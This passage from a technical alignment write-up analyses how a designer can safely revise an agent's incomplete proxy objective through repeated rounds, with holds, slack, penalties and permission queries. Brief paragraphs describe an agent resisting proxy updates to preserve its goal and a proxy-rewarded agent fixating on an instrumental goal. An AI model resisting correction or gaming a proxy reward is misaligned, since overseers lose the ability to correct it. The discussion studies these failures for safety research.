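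Suppose that in the first round the agent raises ad revenue from 1 to only 1.5, using resource taken from well-being. Engagement quality is now the most sensitive attribute and diversity the least, so the human names those two, and the agent raises engagement quality to 1.75. Ad revenue and well-being are then the extremes again, so ad revenue rises to 1.875, then engagement quality to 1.9375, and so on. The attribute raised in each round ends half as far from 2 as the one raised in the round before. Utility rises in every round but never exceeds 17.56, because the state approaches $(2, 2, 6.78, 6.78)$. Since a utility of 20 is available, Proposition 5 is not quite true as stated.

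Requiring a minimum rate of progress keeps the rounds from stalling before they reach the best state. Suppose every round delivers at least a tenth of the gain available from its pair of attributes. The system's states all lie in a compact set, so it must keep returning close to at least one state. If the sensitivities at that state were unequal, the gain available from the pairs chosen nearby would always be at least some positive $g$, and each return would add at least $g/10$. Utility would then grow without limit, which is impossible, so the sensitivities there must be equal.

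The human can get the same result by ending each round when the proxy stops rising, rather than on a fixed date. They then gain all they can from that round's pair of attributes. Long rounds do no harm as long as the agent holds the other attributes exactly constant and the weights are right. If the weights are badly wrong, waiting is risky because utility may peak and then fall within the round.

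### Attributes at their floors

The model gives every attribute a floor, but the proof of Proposition 5 ignores the floors. Consider three attributes that share 4 units of resource, so $C(s) = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 4$, with floors at 0 and

$$U(s) = -e^5\left(e^{-s_1} + e^{-s_2}\right) - e^{-s_3}.$$

This utility is smooth, concave and increasing, as the proposition requires. At $(1, 3, 0)$ the sensitivities are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the human names attributes 1 and 3. The agent does nothing, because attribute 3 is already at its floor and moving resource into it from attribute 1 would lower utility. In the next round the sensitivities are the same, so the human names the same pair and the system stays at a utility of $-63.0$. The best state, $(2, 2, 0)$, has a utility of $-41.2$.

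The repair is to pick the least sensitive attribute among those that can still fall. Here that is attribute 2, and a single round reaches $(2, 2, 0)$. When the repaired rule yields no further change, every attribute above its floor has the same sensitivity $\alpha$, and those at their floors have a sensitivity of at most $\alpha$. The last step of the proof still works, because an attribute at its floor in $s^*$ cannot be lower in $s'$, so its contribution to $U$ is at most $\alpha$ times its contribution to $C$.

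This shows that the repaired rule stops only at a best state. Whether it reaches one is a separate question, which researchers have studied at length in another field, the training of support vector machines. These are classifiers that give each training example a weight. Each weight has a lower and an upper limit, and a shared constraint ties the weights together. Sequential minimal optimisation, a standard training method, changes two weights at a time. *A Class of Parallel Decomposition Algorithms for SVMs Training* (2015) explains that the shared constraint makes two the smallest possible number. The usual choice is the "most violating pair", the weight that most needs to rise and the one that most needs to fall, among those with room to do so. Apart from the upper limits, this is the same as the repaired rule.

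The repaired rule can waste rounds. Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization via Steepest Descent* that the variable chosen to fall may be only slightly above its limit, which makes the step tiny. If ninety of a hundred attributes are just above their floors and have the lowest sensitivities, the human would spend ninety rounds lowering them to their floors, one by one, before the first useful trade. Ramesh and colleagues could not rule out that the number of such steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

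The method does better than that in practice and in later proofs. *Linear Support Vector Regression with Linear Constraints* (2019) reports that the first proof of convergence for sequential minimal optimisation gave no rate. Schmidt and She later proved that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, and that the set of examples with weights above zero stops changing after finitely many steps. For attributes, this would mean that the ones that belong at their floors get there after a finite number of rounds and stay. However, the results cover only the objective that these classifiers use, not every concave utility.

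Ramesh and colleagues also analyse two rules that avoid tiny steps. One picks the pair that could move furthest, which guarantees real progress each time. To apply it, the human would have to judge how far each possible trade could go, as well as ranking the attributes by sensitivity. The other rule lets a step change more than two variables, as long as any extra ones go straight to their limits. In their experiment with limits on the variables, steps under this rule usually changed two variables, occasionally three, and rarely four or five. The equivalent in a round would be a proxy that mentions two attributes plus a few that the human has decided to let fall to their floors.

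### When no pair of attributes offers a gain

Suppose a service is about as good as its weakest part:

$$U(s) = \min(s_1, s_2, s_3) + 0.01\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3),$$

with 6 units of resource to share. At $(1, 1, 4)$ utility is 1.06, and at $(2, 2, 2)$ it is 2.06. But no trade between two attributes helps. Moving a unit from attribute 3 to attribute 1 gives $(2, 1, 3)$, where the weakest part is still at 1. The human would have to name all three attributes at once, and the model doesn't allow a proxy to do that when there are only three.

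Proposition 5 excludes this utility because it is not differentiable where two attributes tie for the minimum. A smooth function that comes close to the minimum does satisfy the assumptions, for example

$$U(s) = -\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\left(e^{-10 s_1} + e^{-10 s_2} + e^{-10 s_3}\right).$$

The state $(1, 1, 4)$ is worth 0.93. The first round evens out attributes 1 and 3 and ends at $(2.5, 1, 2.5)$, worth 1.00. The second ends at $(2.5, 1.75, 1.75)$, worth 1.68 out of a possible 1.89. Both rounds improve the state, but the first gain is only 0.07 and the second is 0.68. A human who took the small gain as a sign that the system was nearly at its best would have stopped before the larger one.

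If utility is not concave, the rounds can stop short of the best state. Suppose a company makes two products that each need two ingredients, so that $U = s_1 s_2 + s_3 s_4 + 0.1\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4)$, with 4 units of resource and floors at 0. At $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ utility is 2.4 and all four sensitivities are 1.1. Moving resource between the two ingredients of one product lowers utility, and moving it from an ingredient of one product to an ingredient of the other leaves utility unchanged, so the rounds stop. But utility is 4.4 at $(2, 2, 0, 0)$, and even a small shift of both ingredients from the second product to the first raises it, so the state where the rounds stop is not even a local maximum.

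The rounds can also stop at a true local best. If the first product were worth twice as much, with $2 s_1 s_2$ in place of $s_1 s_2$, the state $(0, 0, 2, 2)$ would be worth 4.4 and $(2, 2, 0, 0)$ would be worth 8.4. Every small move away from $(0, 0, 2, 2)$ lowers the value, so neither small trades nor changing attributes in pairs leads out of it. To leave that state, someone has to see that the company should switch products altogether.

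### Whether the agent has to be efficient

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the combined scheme requires the assumptions of both remedies, including that the agent is efficient. But the proof of Proposition 5 doesn't use or need this assumption, because an agent that holds the unmentioned attributes at their current levels takes nothing from them that it could waste.

Any resource the agent leaves unused in one round is still available in the next. Suppose that in the first round the agent gets ad revenue and well-being only to 4.5 each, leaving 9.5 units of resource unused and utility at 17 instead of 18. In the second round, the agent has 59.5 units for engagement quality and diversity instead of 50, and can bring both to 5.45, for a utility of 19.91. Two more rounds, each levelling one attribute at 4.5 with one at 5.45, reach $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, two rounds later than without the waste.

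A round with exact holding is safe however far the agent moves, so the speed limit of Proposition 4 is unnecessary too. The scheme needs the minimum rate of progress in place of both assumptions.

The scheme still needs an agent that accepts a new proxy at the start of every round, because one that objects could stop the process at any point. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, and proposes a way to remove this reason. The agent earns the reward it would expect from refusing the update, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Hudson tested this in small gridworlds and, through prompts alone, on language models, which are both quite different from an agent that goes through hundreds of revisions.

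### How many rounds it takes

Proposition 5 shows that the process converges but doesn't give the number of rounds. We can derive that number for utilities like the recommender's. Suppose $U$ is the sum of $L$ attributes whose squares sum to at most $R$. Write $x_i = s_i^2$ for the resource that attribute $i$ uses. Its sensitivity is $1/(2\sqrt{x_i})$, so the most sensitive attribute uses the least resource and the least sensitive uses the most. If no resource is idle, the agent's best move in each round is to split this pair's resource equally, which replaces the largest and smallest $x_i$ with their average.

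In the best state every $x_i$ equals the mean $m = R/L$. The squared imbalance $V = \sum_i (x_i - m)^2$ measures how far away that is. Replacing two numbers $a$ and $b$ by their average lowers $V$ by $(a-b)^2/2$. Let $D$ be the gap between the largest and the smallest $x_i$. Every $x_i$ lies within $D/2$ of the point halfway between them, and the sum of squared distances is smallest when taken from the mean, so $V \le L D^2/4$. The round lowers $V$ by $D^2/2$, which is at least $2V/L$, and so

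$$V_{\text{after}} \ \le\ \left(1 - \frac{2}{L}\right) V_{\text{before}}.$$

In the recommender, the resource goes from $(1, 1, 49, 49)$ to $(25, 1, 49, 25)$ to $(25, 25, 25, 25)$, and $V$ goes from 2304 to 1152 to 0. With four attributes, the bound guarantees that $V$ at least halves in each round, and the first round halves it exactly. The shortfall in utility is at most $V/(2m^{3/2})$, so this limit shrinks by the same factor as $V$.

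With 100 attributes, each round removes at least 2% of the remaining imbalance, so 228 rounds are enough to cut it a hundredfold. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the starting point. If half the attributes use too much resource and half use too little, all by the same amount, 50 rounds reach the best state exactly. Whenever all 100 attributes start at the wrong level, at least 50 rounds are needed, because each round changes only two.

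Repeated rounds do not always reach the best state exactly. In *A phase transition for repeated averages*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and colleagues (2019) studied a process that repeatedly picks two numbers from a list at random and replaces both with their average. They show that the numbers become exactly equal from every starting point only if the list's length is a power of 2. With three attributes, one of which starts with all the resource, repeated halving produces shares such as a half, a quarter or three eighths, but never a third, so the rounds get as close to the best state as one likes without reaching it.

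The same paper also shows that when the pair is random, the expected imbalance is multiplied by exactly $1 - 1/(L-1)$ at each step. For 100 attributes, a hundredfold reduction takes 454 rounds on average, about twice the 228 that suffice when the human picks the extremes. So a human who cannot rank the attributes by sensitivity can draw pairs at random, and a badly chosen pair wastes a round but does no harm. This matters because a referee of the original paper doubted that anyone could know the sensitivities. The human still needs a list of the attributes to draw from and must be able to weigh the two drawn against each other.

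Even that last requirement can be weakened. In *Maximal Dissent*, Verma, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) study networks of computers that each hold an estimate and can average it only with their neighbours. At each step, the two neighbours that disagree most replace their estimates with the average of the two. Each step multiplies the imbalance by at most $1 - 1/((n-1)d^2)$, where $n$ is the number of computers and $d$ is the longest distance between any two, counted in links. If every pair is linked, $d$ is 1 and this bound is weaker than the $1 - 2/L$ derived above, but it also covers cases where many pairs have no link.

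Suppose the designer of a system with 100 attributes can weigh each of them against ad revenue but cannot compare any two of the others directly. Each round must then include ad revenue. In network terms, ad revenue is a hub with 99 neighbours and $d$ is 2, so the factor is $1 - 1/396$. A hundredfold cut takes at most 1,822 rounds. The designer needs only 99 comparisons instead of 4,950, but the process takes more rounds.

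The process also takes more rounds when the agent is slow. In a full round, the agent moves half of the gap between the two $x_i$ from one attribute to the other. If it moves only a tenth of the gap, the same calculation gives a factor of $1 - 0.72/L$.

| How the rounds go (100 attributes, utility a plain sum) | Factor per round | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least sensitive, agent finishes each round | 0.980 | at most 228 |
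| Random pair, agent finishes each round | 0.990 | 454 on average |
| Most and least sensitive, agent moves a tenth of the gap | 0.993 | at most 638 |
| Every pair includes ad revenue, largest gap first | 0.997 | at most 1,822 |

For other utilities, the closest result is Theorem 2.3 of Ramesh and colleagues. They minimise a smooth function of $n$ variables whose sum is fixed, and at each step they change the variables with the largest and smallest partial derivatives. This is the rule of Proposition 5 when every attribute uses the resource at the same constant rate, with the sign reversed because they minimise. Each step multiplies the gap to the optimum by at most $1 - 2\mu_1/L_2$, where $L_2$ limits how fast the partial derivatives can change and $\mu_1$ measures how sharply the function curves around its optimum. Progress is slow if the derivatives change quickly in some places and the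 function is nearly flat in others.

The number of variables, $n$, can affect this factor indirectly through $\mu_1$, which may be as small as $1/n$ times the usual measure of curvature. This happens for the squared imbalance, where the theorem gives $1 - 2/n$, matching the direct calculation.

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that choosing the extremes can be faster than choosing at random by a factor between $n$ and $n^2$. That factor compares two guarantees, and the one for random pairs can be very loose. For the squared imbalance with 100 variables, it allows for about 46,000 steps, while the exact calculation by Chatterjee and colleagues gives 454. Choosing the extremes is still the faster method, and it was faster every time in Ramesh and colleagues' tests on least-squares problems with 1,000 variables.

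The attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities are not always the best pair. A very high sensitivity can vanish after a small improvement. For example, a broken link on the video site's home page is urgent to fix but takes only a minute. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also try rules that divide the difference between two derivatives by a measure of how quickly they change. These rules converged faster than the plain one when the variables' derivatives changed at very different rates, but made little difference when the rates were similar.

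Each step of the scheme in Proposition 5 requires a new proxy from the human and a real change in the world from the agent, so a few hundred steps take much longer than they do when a computer trains a classifier. At one round a week, 228 rounds take more than four years, and the human's values and the shared resource would have to stay the same throughout. Larger proxies shorten the process. If the designer can compare ten attributes and name the five most and the five least sensitive, one round achieves at least as much as five rounds with one pair each. When half of the 100 attributes have too much resource and half too little, ten rounds are then enough instead of fifty.

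## What is given up by holding attributes fixed

The guarantees so far show that utility does not fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their results for the two separate remedies do not show how much utility the human gains, and a round with exact holding can be safe but gain nothing. The forgone gain of a round is the extra utility the human could have had if the held attributes had been allowed to change. When the designer of the recommender names ad revenue and well-being at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, the round ends with a utility of 18 although 20 was available, so the forgone gain is 2.

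### The price of a hold

Suppose a round has ended at its best state. No resource is idle, and, as in the proof of Proposition 5, every mentioned attribute above its floor has the same sensitivity, $\lambda$. Now let the human shift the level of held attribute $k$ by a small amount. This has a direct effect on utility, at the rate $\partial U/\partial s_k$. It also takes up resource at the rate $\partial C/\partial s_k$, and that resource has to come from the mentioned attributes, where each unit was yielding $\lambda$. The total effect is

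$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_k} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_k} \;=\; (\sigma_k - \lambda)\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the sensitivity of attribute $k$. This is the price of the hold. If it is positive, the hold is keeping the attribute from rising to a better level, and if it is negative, the hold is keeping it from falling.

When ad revenue and engagement quality are the mentioned pair at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Diversity has a sensitivity of 1/14 and uses 14 units of resource per unit, so its price is $(1/14 - 1/2) \times 14 = -6$. At the margin, the human loses 1 from a one-unit reduction in diversity, but the freed resource adds 7 to the other two attributes, for a net gain of about 6.

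The price holds only for small changes. Lowering diversity by 0.1 gains 0.50, slightly less than the 0.6 that the price suggests, and lowering it by a whole unit gains 2.48. The price never understates the gain, though, when $U$ is concave and $C$ convex. The two inequalities that ended the proof of Proposition 5 give, for any feasible state $s'$ and the round's best state $s$,

$$U(s') - U(s) \ \le\ \sum_{k \in \mathcal K} (\sigma_k - \lambda)\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_k}\,(s'_k - s_k),$$

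since the terms for the mentioned attributes cancel. So the prices limit how much the human can still gain by changing the held attributes.

This limit is a better guide to when to stop than the size of the last gain. In the earlier example of a service about as good as its weakest part, the round that ended at $(2.5, 1, 2.5)$ gained only 0.07. But letting the weakest part rise would have added utility at a rate of about 1 per unit, and 0.89 of utility was still available.

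The recommender has six possible pairs at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$. A plus sign in the last column means the human would gain from more of the attribute, and a minus sign means they would gain from less.

| Mentioned pair | End of round (A, B, C, D) | Gain | Forgone gain | Price of each hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0 | 4 | C −6, D −6 |
| A, C | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 2 | 2 | B +0.8, D −0.4 |
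| A, D | (5, 1, 7, 5) | 2 | 2 | B +0.8, C −0.4 |
| B, C | (1, 5, 5, 7) | 2 | 2 | A +0.8, D −0.4 |
| B, D | (1, 5, 7, 5) | 2 | 2 | A +0.8, C −0.4 |
| C, D | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0 | 4 | A +0.86, B +0.86 |

The pairs $\{A, B\}$ and $\{C, D\}$ leave the system in the same state and forgo the same 4, but their prices look very different because a unit of diversity at 7 uses seven times as much resource as a unit of ad revenue at 1. Per unit of resource, the price is 0.43 for both pairs.

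Naming one more attribute can recover most of the loss. If the designer names ad revenue, engagement quality, and diversity, the three share 51 units of resource, each ends at 4.12, and utility reaches 19.37. This recovers 3.37 of the 4 units of utility lost when the designer names only the first two.

### Delay, a bad status quo and impossible tasks

Later rounds can make most of the trades that a hold blocks, so the human mainly loses time. For example, a system might have 100 attributes, half at 1 and half at 7, with the same kind of utility and constraint as the recommender. Each round brings one low and one high attribute to the same level, which raises utility by 2, so fifty rounds gain the full 100. At one round a week, the human loses as much as if the whole improvement had arrived at once, 24.5 weeks late.

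Each round also takes roughly the same amount of the designer's attention, while the gains shrink. Levelling a pair of attributes at 1 and 7 gains 2, a pair at 4 and 6 gains 0.2, and a pair at 4.9 and 5.1 gains 0.002. At some point, the next round is worth less than the effort of planning it, so a sensible designer stops before reaching the best state.

If the designer can never mention an attribute, because nobody can measure it or weigh it against anything, the agent holds it at its current level permanently. The loss then depends on how good that level is. With well-being fixed at 7, the other three attributes can bring utility to at most 19.37. If an earlier system had already driven well-being down to 1, the agent would keep it there, and utility could reach at most 18.23.

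Holding an attribute exactly fixed, unlike setting a floor, also blocks improvements that nobody asked for. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue that methods that penalise an agent for any departure from a baseline may discourage good side effects along with bad ones, because they take no account of what people want.

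Holding can also make things worse when conditions deteriorate. Suppose the recommender has reached $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ when users' attention shrinks from 100 units to 64. If the proxy mentions ad revenue and engagement quality, the other two still take up 50 units, and the mentioned pair has to absorb the entire shortage. Each falls to 2.65, for a utility of 15.29, while an even cut would give $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, worth 16. If attention fell below 50, no state would satisfy the hold at all. (Whether the agent should work against changes like this is a question about which levels count as current.)

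Some tasks are impossible under an exact hold. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room without dirtying a rug that covers the whole floor. Similarly, if every change to the ranking affects community well-being a little, an exact hold on well-being prevents the recommender from changing the ranking at all.

### Slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that people will accept some side effects if avoiding them would interfere too much with the main task. If the robot needs ten times as long to push the box around the rug, its owner may prefer some dirt. The agent may therefore do worse on its main task, by up to a set amount called the slack, to reduce side effects.

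They model the setting as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a next state with some probability. The agent has one reward function for its task and a separate one for side effects, which records penalties. Let $V_1^*$ be the highest expected task reward the agent can get from its starting point, and $V_1^{\pi}$ what it gets under policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions). The agent looks for the policy with the smallest expected penalty among those that satisfy

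$$V_1^* - V_1^{\pi} \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slack. To enforce this limit, the planner allows an action only if its expected task reward falls short of the best action's by at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step further in the future. A shortfall of that size at every step adds up to $\delta$. In their experiments $\gamma$ is 0.95, so a slack of 2 allows a shortfall of 0.1 per step.

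Keeping the two reward functions separate also means nobody has to decide how many minutes a cleaning bill is worth, and learning about side effects cannot corrupt the part of the agent's model that describes its task.

The planner can also calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It solves the task once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects, then takes the difference in expected reward. If the second problem has no solution, as with the wall-to-wall rug, the slack is infinite.

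This number is the total task reward given up by a strict hold, which may be a poor guide to what the human loses. In the recommender, the proxy $s_A + s_B$ can reach 14.14 if nothing protects the other two attributes, but only 2 if the agent holds them. The smallest slack that avoids side effects is therefore 12.14, or 86% of the maximum. Yet the human is better off at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, the state the agent holds, than at the proxy's optimum.

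Suppose the agent may fall short of 14.14 by a given percentage and uses that freedom to minimize the combined drop in diversity and well-being.

| Slack, as a share of the best proxy value | End state (A, B, C, D) | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |
| 15% | (6.01, 6.01, 3.72, 3.72) | 19.47 |
| 29% | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 50% | (3.54, 3.54, 6.12, 6.12) | 19.32 |
| 86% | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |

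The first 15% of slack raises utility by more than 5, and with any slack between 15% and 50% the agent gets close to the best state in a single round. Under a strict hold on diversity and well-being, utility would have stayed at 16. However, the agent has to be able to measure both attributes to limit their fall, and someone has to choose the slack.

Too much slack is wasteful because the agent uses all of it if doing so reduces side effects, however slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, giving up half of the expected task value avoids side effects completely, while giving up a quarter leaves a penalty of three units. In many settings, avoiding that penalty would not be worth giving up the second quarter. In the recommender, raising the slack from 29% to 86% preserves 4 units of diversity and well-being but loses 8 units of ad revenue and engagement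 quality.

### What the experiments found

The agents in these experiments have to learn which of their actions have side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several sources of feedback, using an oracle in place of the human.

| Feedback | How the agent learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | It asks about random actions and hears the exact penalty | People can rarely name exact penalties |
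| Strict approval | The human rejects every action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | The human rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | The human watches a run, stops a bad action and names a better one | The human has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Actions that differ from the human's count as harmful | States outside the demonstrations teach nothing |
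| Exploration | The agent tries random actions with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | Risky outside a simulator |

A statistical model then extended these lessons to situations the agent had not encountered. In one domain, an agent pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid. Each step had a cost of 1, and pushing the box over certain surfaces brought a penalty of 5 or 10. In the other, a simulated car could drive slowly at a cost of 2 per step or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was near.

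Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the side effects after 500 samples. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always help, even with more data. Strict approval did worse when the box could not reach its goal without crossing a bad surface, because the agent couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm and so couldn't choose the lesser one. All the methods depended on the agent observing the right things, and an agent whose description of the world left out surface type learned little about rugs.

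Avoiding side effects added little to the task's expected cost in both domains. When all side effects could be avoided, the slack needed was typically within 15% of that cost, so Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% when some could not be avoided. As they raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, the penalties tended to fall, while the cost of the main task hardly changed. A detour around a rug adds little cost on a mostly empty grid. The recommender is a harder case because its attributes all compete for the same resource, and the equivalent figure there was 86%.

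*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) has the human help reduce side effects by changing the surroundings. The human might cover a rug with a protective sheet, for example, and the agent then replans its route. The slack on the agent's task and the human's tolerance for side effects are separate limits. If the side effects exceed that tolerance, the human picks the change with the largest value of penalty reduction minus the cost of making the change.

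In the 2022 experiments, covering a rug had a cost of 0.2 per unit of area and removing it 0.4, while pushing the box over it carried a penalty of 5. After watching at most five of the agent's runs, the designer could find a change that removed the side effects with no slack. In the driving domain, where the car had to slow down for potholes or take a longer route around them, side effects disappeared at a slack of 25%, regardless of the human's tolerance.

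In the attribute model, covering the rug changes the constraint $C$ so that two attributes stop competing. Holding one fixed then no longer limits the other, but this only works where the human controls the surroundings. Saisubramanian and colleagues also warn that a permanent change may get in the way of other agents or later tasks.

### How much loss people accept

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) provides some evidence on what users would choose, from a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The study began with 500 people, invited 300 of them to two surveys and received 183 valid responses to each. One survey was about a robot cleaner that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor, and the other was about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes harshly at stop signs.

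Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted them to be as small as possible. They were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance on the main task, such as a longer route, in return for fewer side effects. Support was stronger for the car, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers doing the same.

These answers support the idea of a limited loss in both directions. But the questions were hypothetical and concerned minor annoyances, and someone who agrees to a longer route has not said whether it may be 5% or 25% longer. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right slack requires a deep understanding of the trade-offs, and suggest showing users what the agent would do at several values and letting them pick one.

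### Charging for changes instead of forbidding them

Allowing some slack limits the loss on the mentioned attributes. The designer can also penalize the agent for changing a held attribute instead of forbidding the change. When the agent lowers attribute $k$ slightly, the mentioned attributes gain $\lambda\,\partial C/\partial s_k$ per unit, so the human is better off if they value a unit of attribute $k$ at less than this gain. In the recommender, with ad revenue and engagement quality mentioned, the break-even value of diversity is 7, so holding it fixed is right only if the human values diversity more than seven times as much as ad revenue.

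The break-even weight on diversity falls as the cut gets larger. A cut of 0.1 in diversity is worthwhile if diversity's weight is below 6.04, a cut of one unit if it is below 3.48, and a cut of two units if it is below 2.61.

A penalty lets the agent work out how far to lower the unmentioned attributes, diversity and well-being. Suppose the designer subtracts $p$ from the proxy for every unit by which either attribute falls, and adds nothing when either rises. The agent then lowers them by a total of $d$ only if the mentioned attributes gain at least $pd$. If the human's weight on each unmentioned attribute is at most $p$, the human loses at most $pd$ from the reduction, so they cannot end up worse off overall. The designer should therefore set $p$ to the highest weight they consider possible, even if their best guess is much lower.

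| Charge per unit of C or D lost | End state (A, B, C, D) | Change in utility if C and D are worth 1 each | If they are worth 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more (same as a hold) | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (2.24, 2.24, 6.71, 6.71) | +1.89 | +0.72 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | +4 | −4 |
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | −1.86 | −29.86 |

With a charge of 3, the designer gains something in both cases from a pair that yields nothing under a strict hold. A charge of 1 is ideal if the designer has guessed the weights correctly, but it loses 4 if the true weights are 3. A cautious charge can still be too low, but the loss is then limited. If diversity and well-being were worth 5 each, the charge of 3 would lose 0.45.

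If a held attribute is allowed to fall by a set amount, an optimising agent will lower it by the full amount, but if reductions are penalised instead, the agent will lower it only as far as the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

Experiments on side effects show how much depends on knowing how large the penalty for a change should be. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted an older method that multiplies the agent's deviation from a baseline by a fixed number and subtracts this penalty from the task reward. When the agent had to learn the size of the harm from feedback, the method did poorly however much feedback the agent received. With a perfect model of the harm, the method did much better and sometimes matched an agent that knew everything from the start.

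Rewarding the agent for raising a held attribute is riskier than penalizing it when the attribute falls. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small environment with a terminal goal, which the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal one. Reaching the terminal goal earns a reward of $M$. The proxy reward matches the true reward except that it also gives $M/20$ for the instrumental goal. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal permanently, because it can collect $M/20$ at every step there, while reaching the terminal goal is followed by a very long time in a state with little reward.

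A designer may value diversity mainly because it keeps users engaged. An agent given a small reward for each extra unit of diversity might then keep increasing it long after the increases had stopped helping anyone. A penalty only for falling below the reference level does not create this incentive, because the agent gets no reward for going above that level.

Like the earlier bound on drift, a charge requires an upper limit on each held attribute's weight and a way to measure how far the attribute has moved. Mentioning the attribute requires more knowledge, because its weight must be roughly correct. A designer who knows the weights that well can do slightly better with a strict hold, since naming ad revenue and well-being reaches 18 in one round, compared with 17.89 for the charge of 3. The charge is more useful when there is no good pair of attributes to name, when rounds take many resources,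 or when the hold would otherwise be permanent.

If the possible harm has no upper limit, no finite penalty is large enough to be safe. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and say that for safety-critical ones the agent would have to put avoiding the harm ahead of its task. Holding attributes strictly fixed already puts avoiding the harm first.

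## Asking which attributes may change

An agent that plans ahead can work out alone how much a hold limits what it can achieve on the mentioned attributes, but only the human can tell it how much the held attribute matters. The agent can therefore keep holding everything it has no permission to change, look for the holds that limit it most, and ask the human about those.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a method for asking a user which attributes may change. The user gives an agent a task and names a few things it may change and a few it must not, such as a priceless vase. Users rarely have the time or foresight to cover the rest, and they may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense, such as knowing that an open door lets the cat out. Asking about every remaining item would exhaust the user, so the agent has to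 be selective.

### Free, locked and unknown features

The agent plans in a factored Markov decision process, where a state is a list of values, one for each feature of the world, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. An action usually changes only a few features. A feature resembles an attribute, except that the human may not care about it at all, and the agent needs to find out whether they do.

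The agent sorts the features into three groups. It knows that it may change the free ones, such as its own location, and that it must never change the locked ones. The rest are unknown, meaning that the user considers each one either free or locked but the agent can't tell which. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge may be incomplete but is not wrong.

Until it has an answer, the agent treats every unknown feature as locked. Its best plan under this restriction is what Zhang and colleagues call a safely-optimal policy, and linear programming can find it. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The agent maximises

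$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

under two conditions. The visits to each state have to match the ways of getting there, and $x(s,a)$ has to be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

Locked and unknown features must keep exactly their initial values throughout, so even opening a door and closing it again breaks the condition. Getting the user's permission to change a feature never lowers the agent's expected reward, since the agent can still follow its old plan.

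### Which features are worth asking about

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot in the bottom left corner of a floor has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, any of three boxes or any of three doors. The boxes might hold something fragile. Door 1 is open, and doors 2 and 3 are closed. The paper describes four quick routes and mentions slower ones. The times below and the route that changes nothing are added for illustration.

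| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 2 |
| Through door 1, moving box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 5 |
| Through door 1, moving box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 6 |
| Through door 1, around the boxes | door 2 | 8 |
| The long way round | nothing | 20 |

With seven unknown features, the user could have any of 128 combinations of permissions in mind. Routes matter only if they are the best under at least one of these combinations, and a feature is relevant only if one of these routes changes it. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant because no answer about them would alter the robot's choice.

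The algorithm finds the relevant features without trying all 128 combinations. It begins with nothing locked, which gives the carpet route, so the carpet is relevant. Locking the carpet gives the route that moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both of those are relevant. Locking the carpet and box 1 gives the route that moves box 2. The algorithm continues until it finds no new features, skipping any combination that still allows an earlier route. For example, it skips locking only box 1 because that still allows the carpet route. Of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features, it skips 11 and solves 5. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

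### Choosing a question by regret

The robot may interrupt the user once to ask about at most $k$ features, and the user says whether each one is free or locked. If $k$ is 2, the robot has to choose among six pairs of relevant features.

Let $u(q, c)$ be the value of the agent's best plan after it has asked about the features in $q$, when the features in $c$ are the ones that are really free. The agent may then change only unknown features that are in both sets. The maximum regret of a question is

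$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\ \big[\,u(q', c) - u(q, c)\,\big],$$

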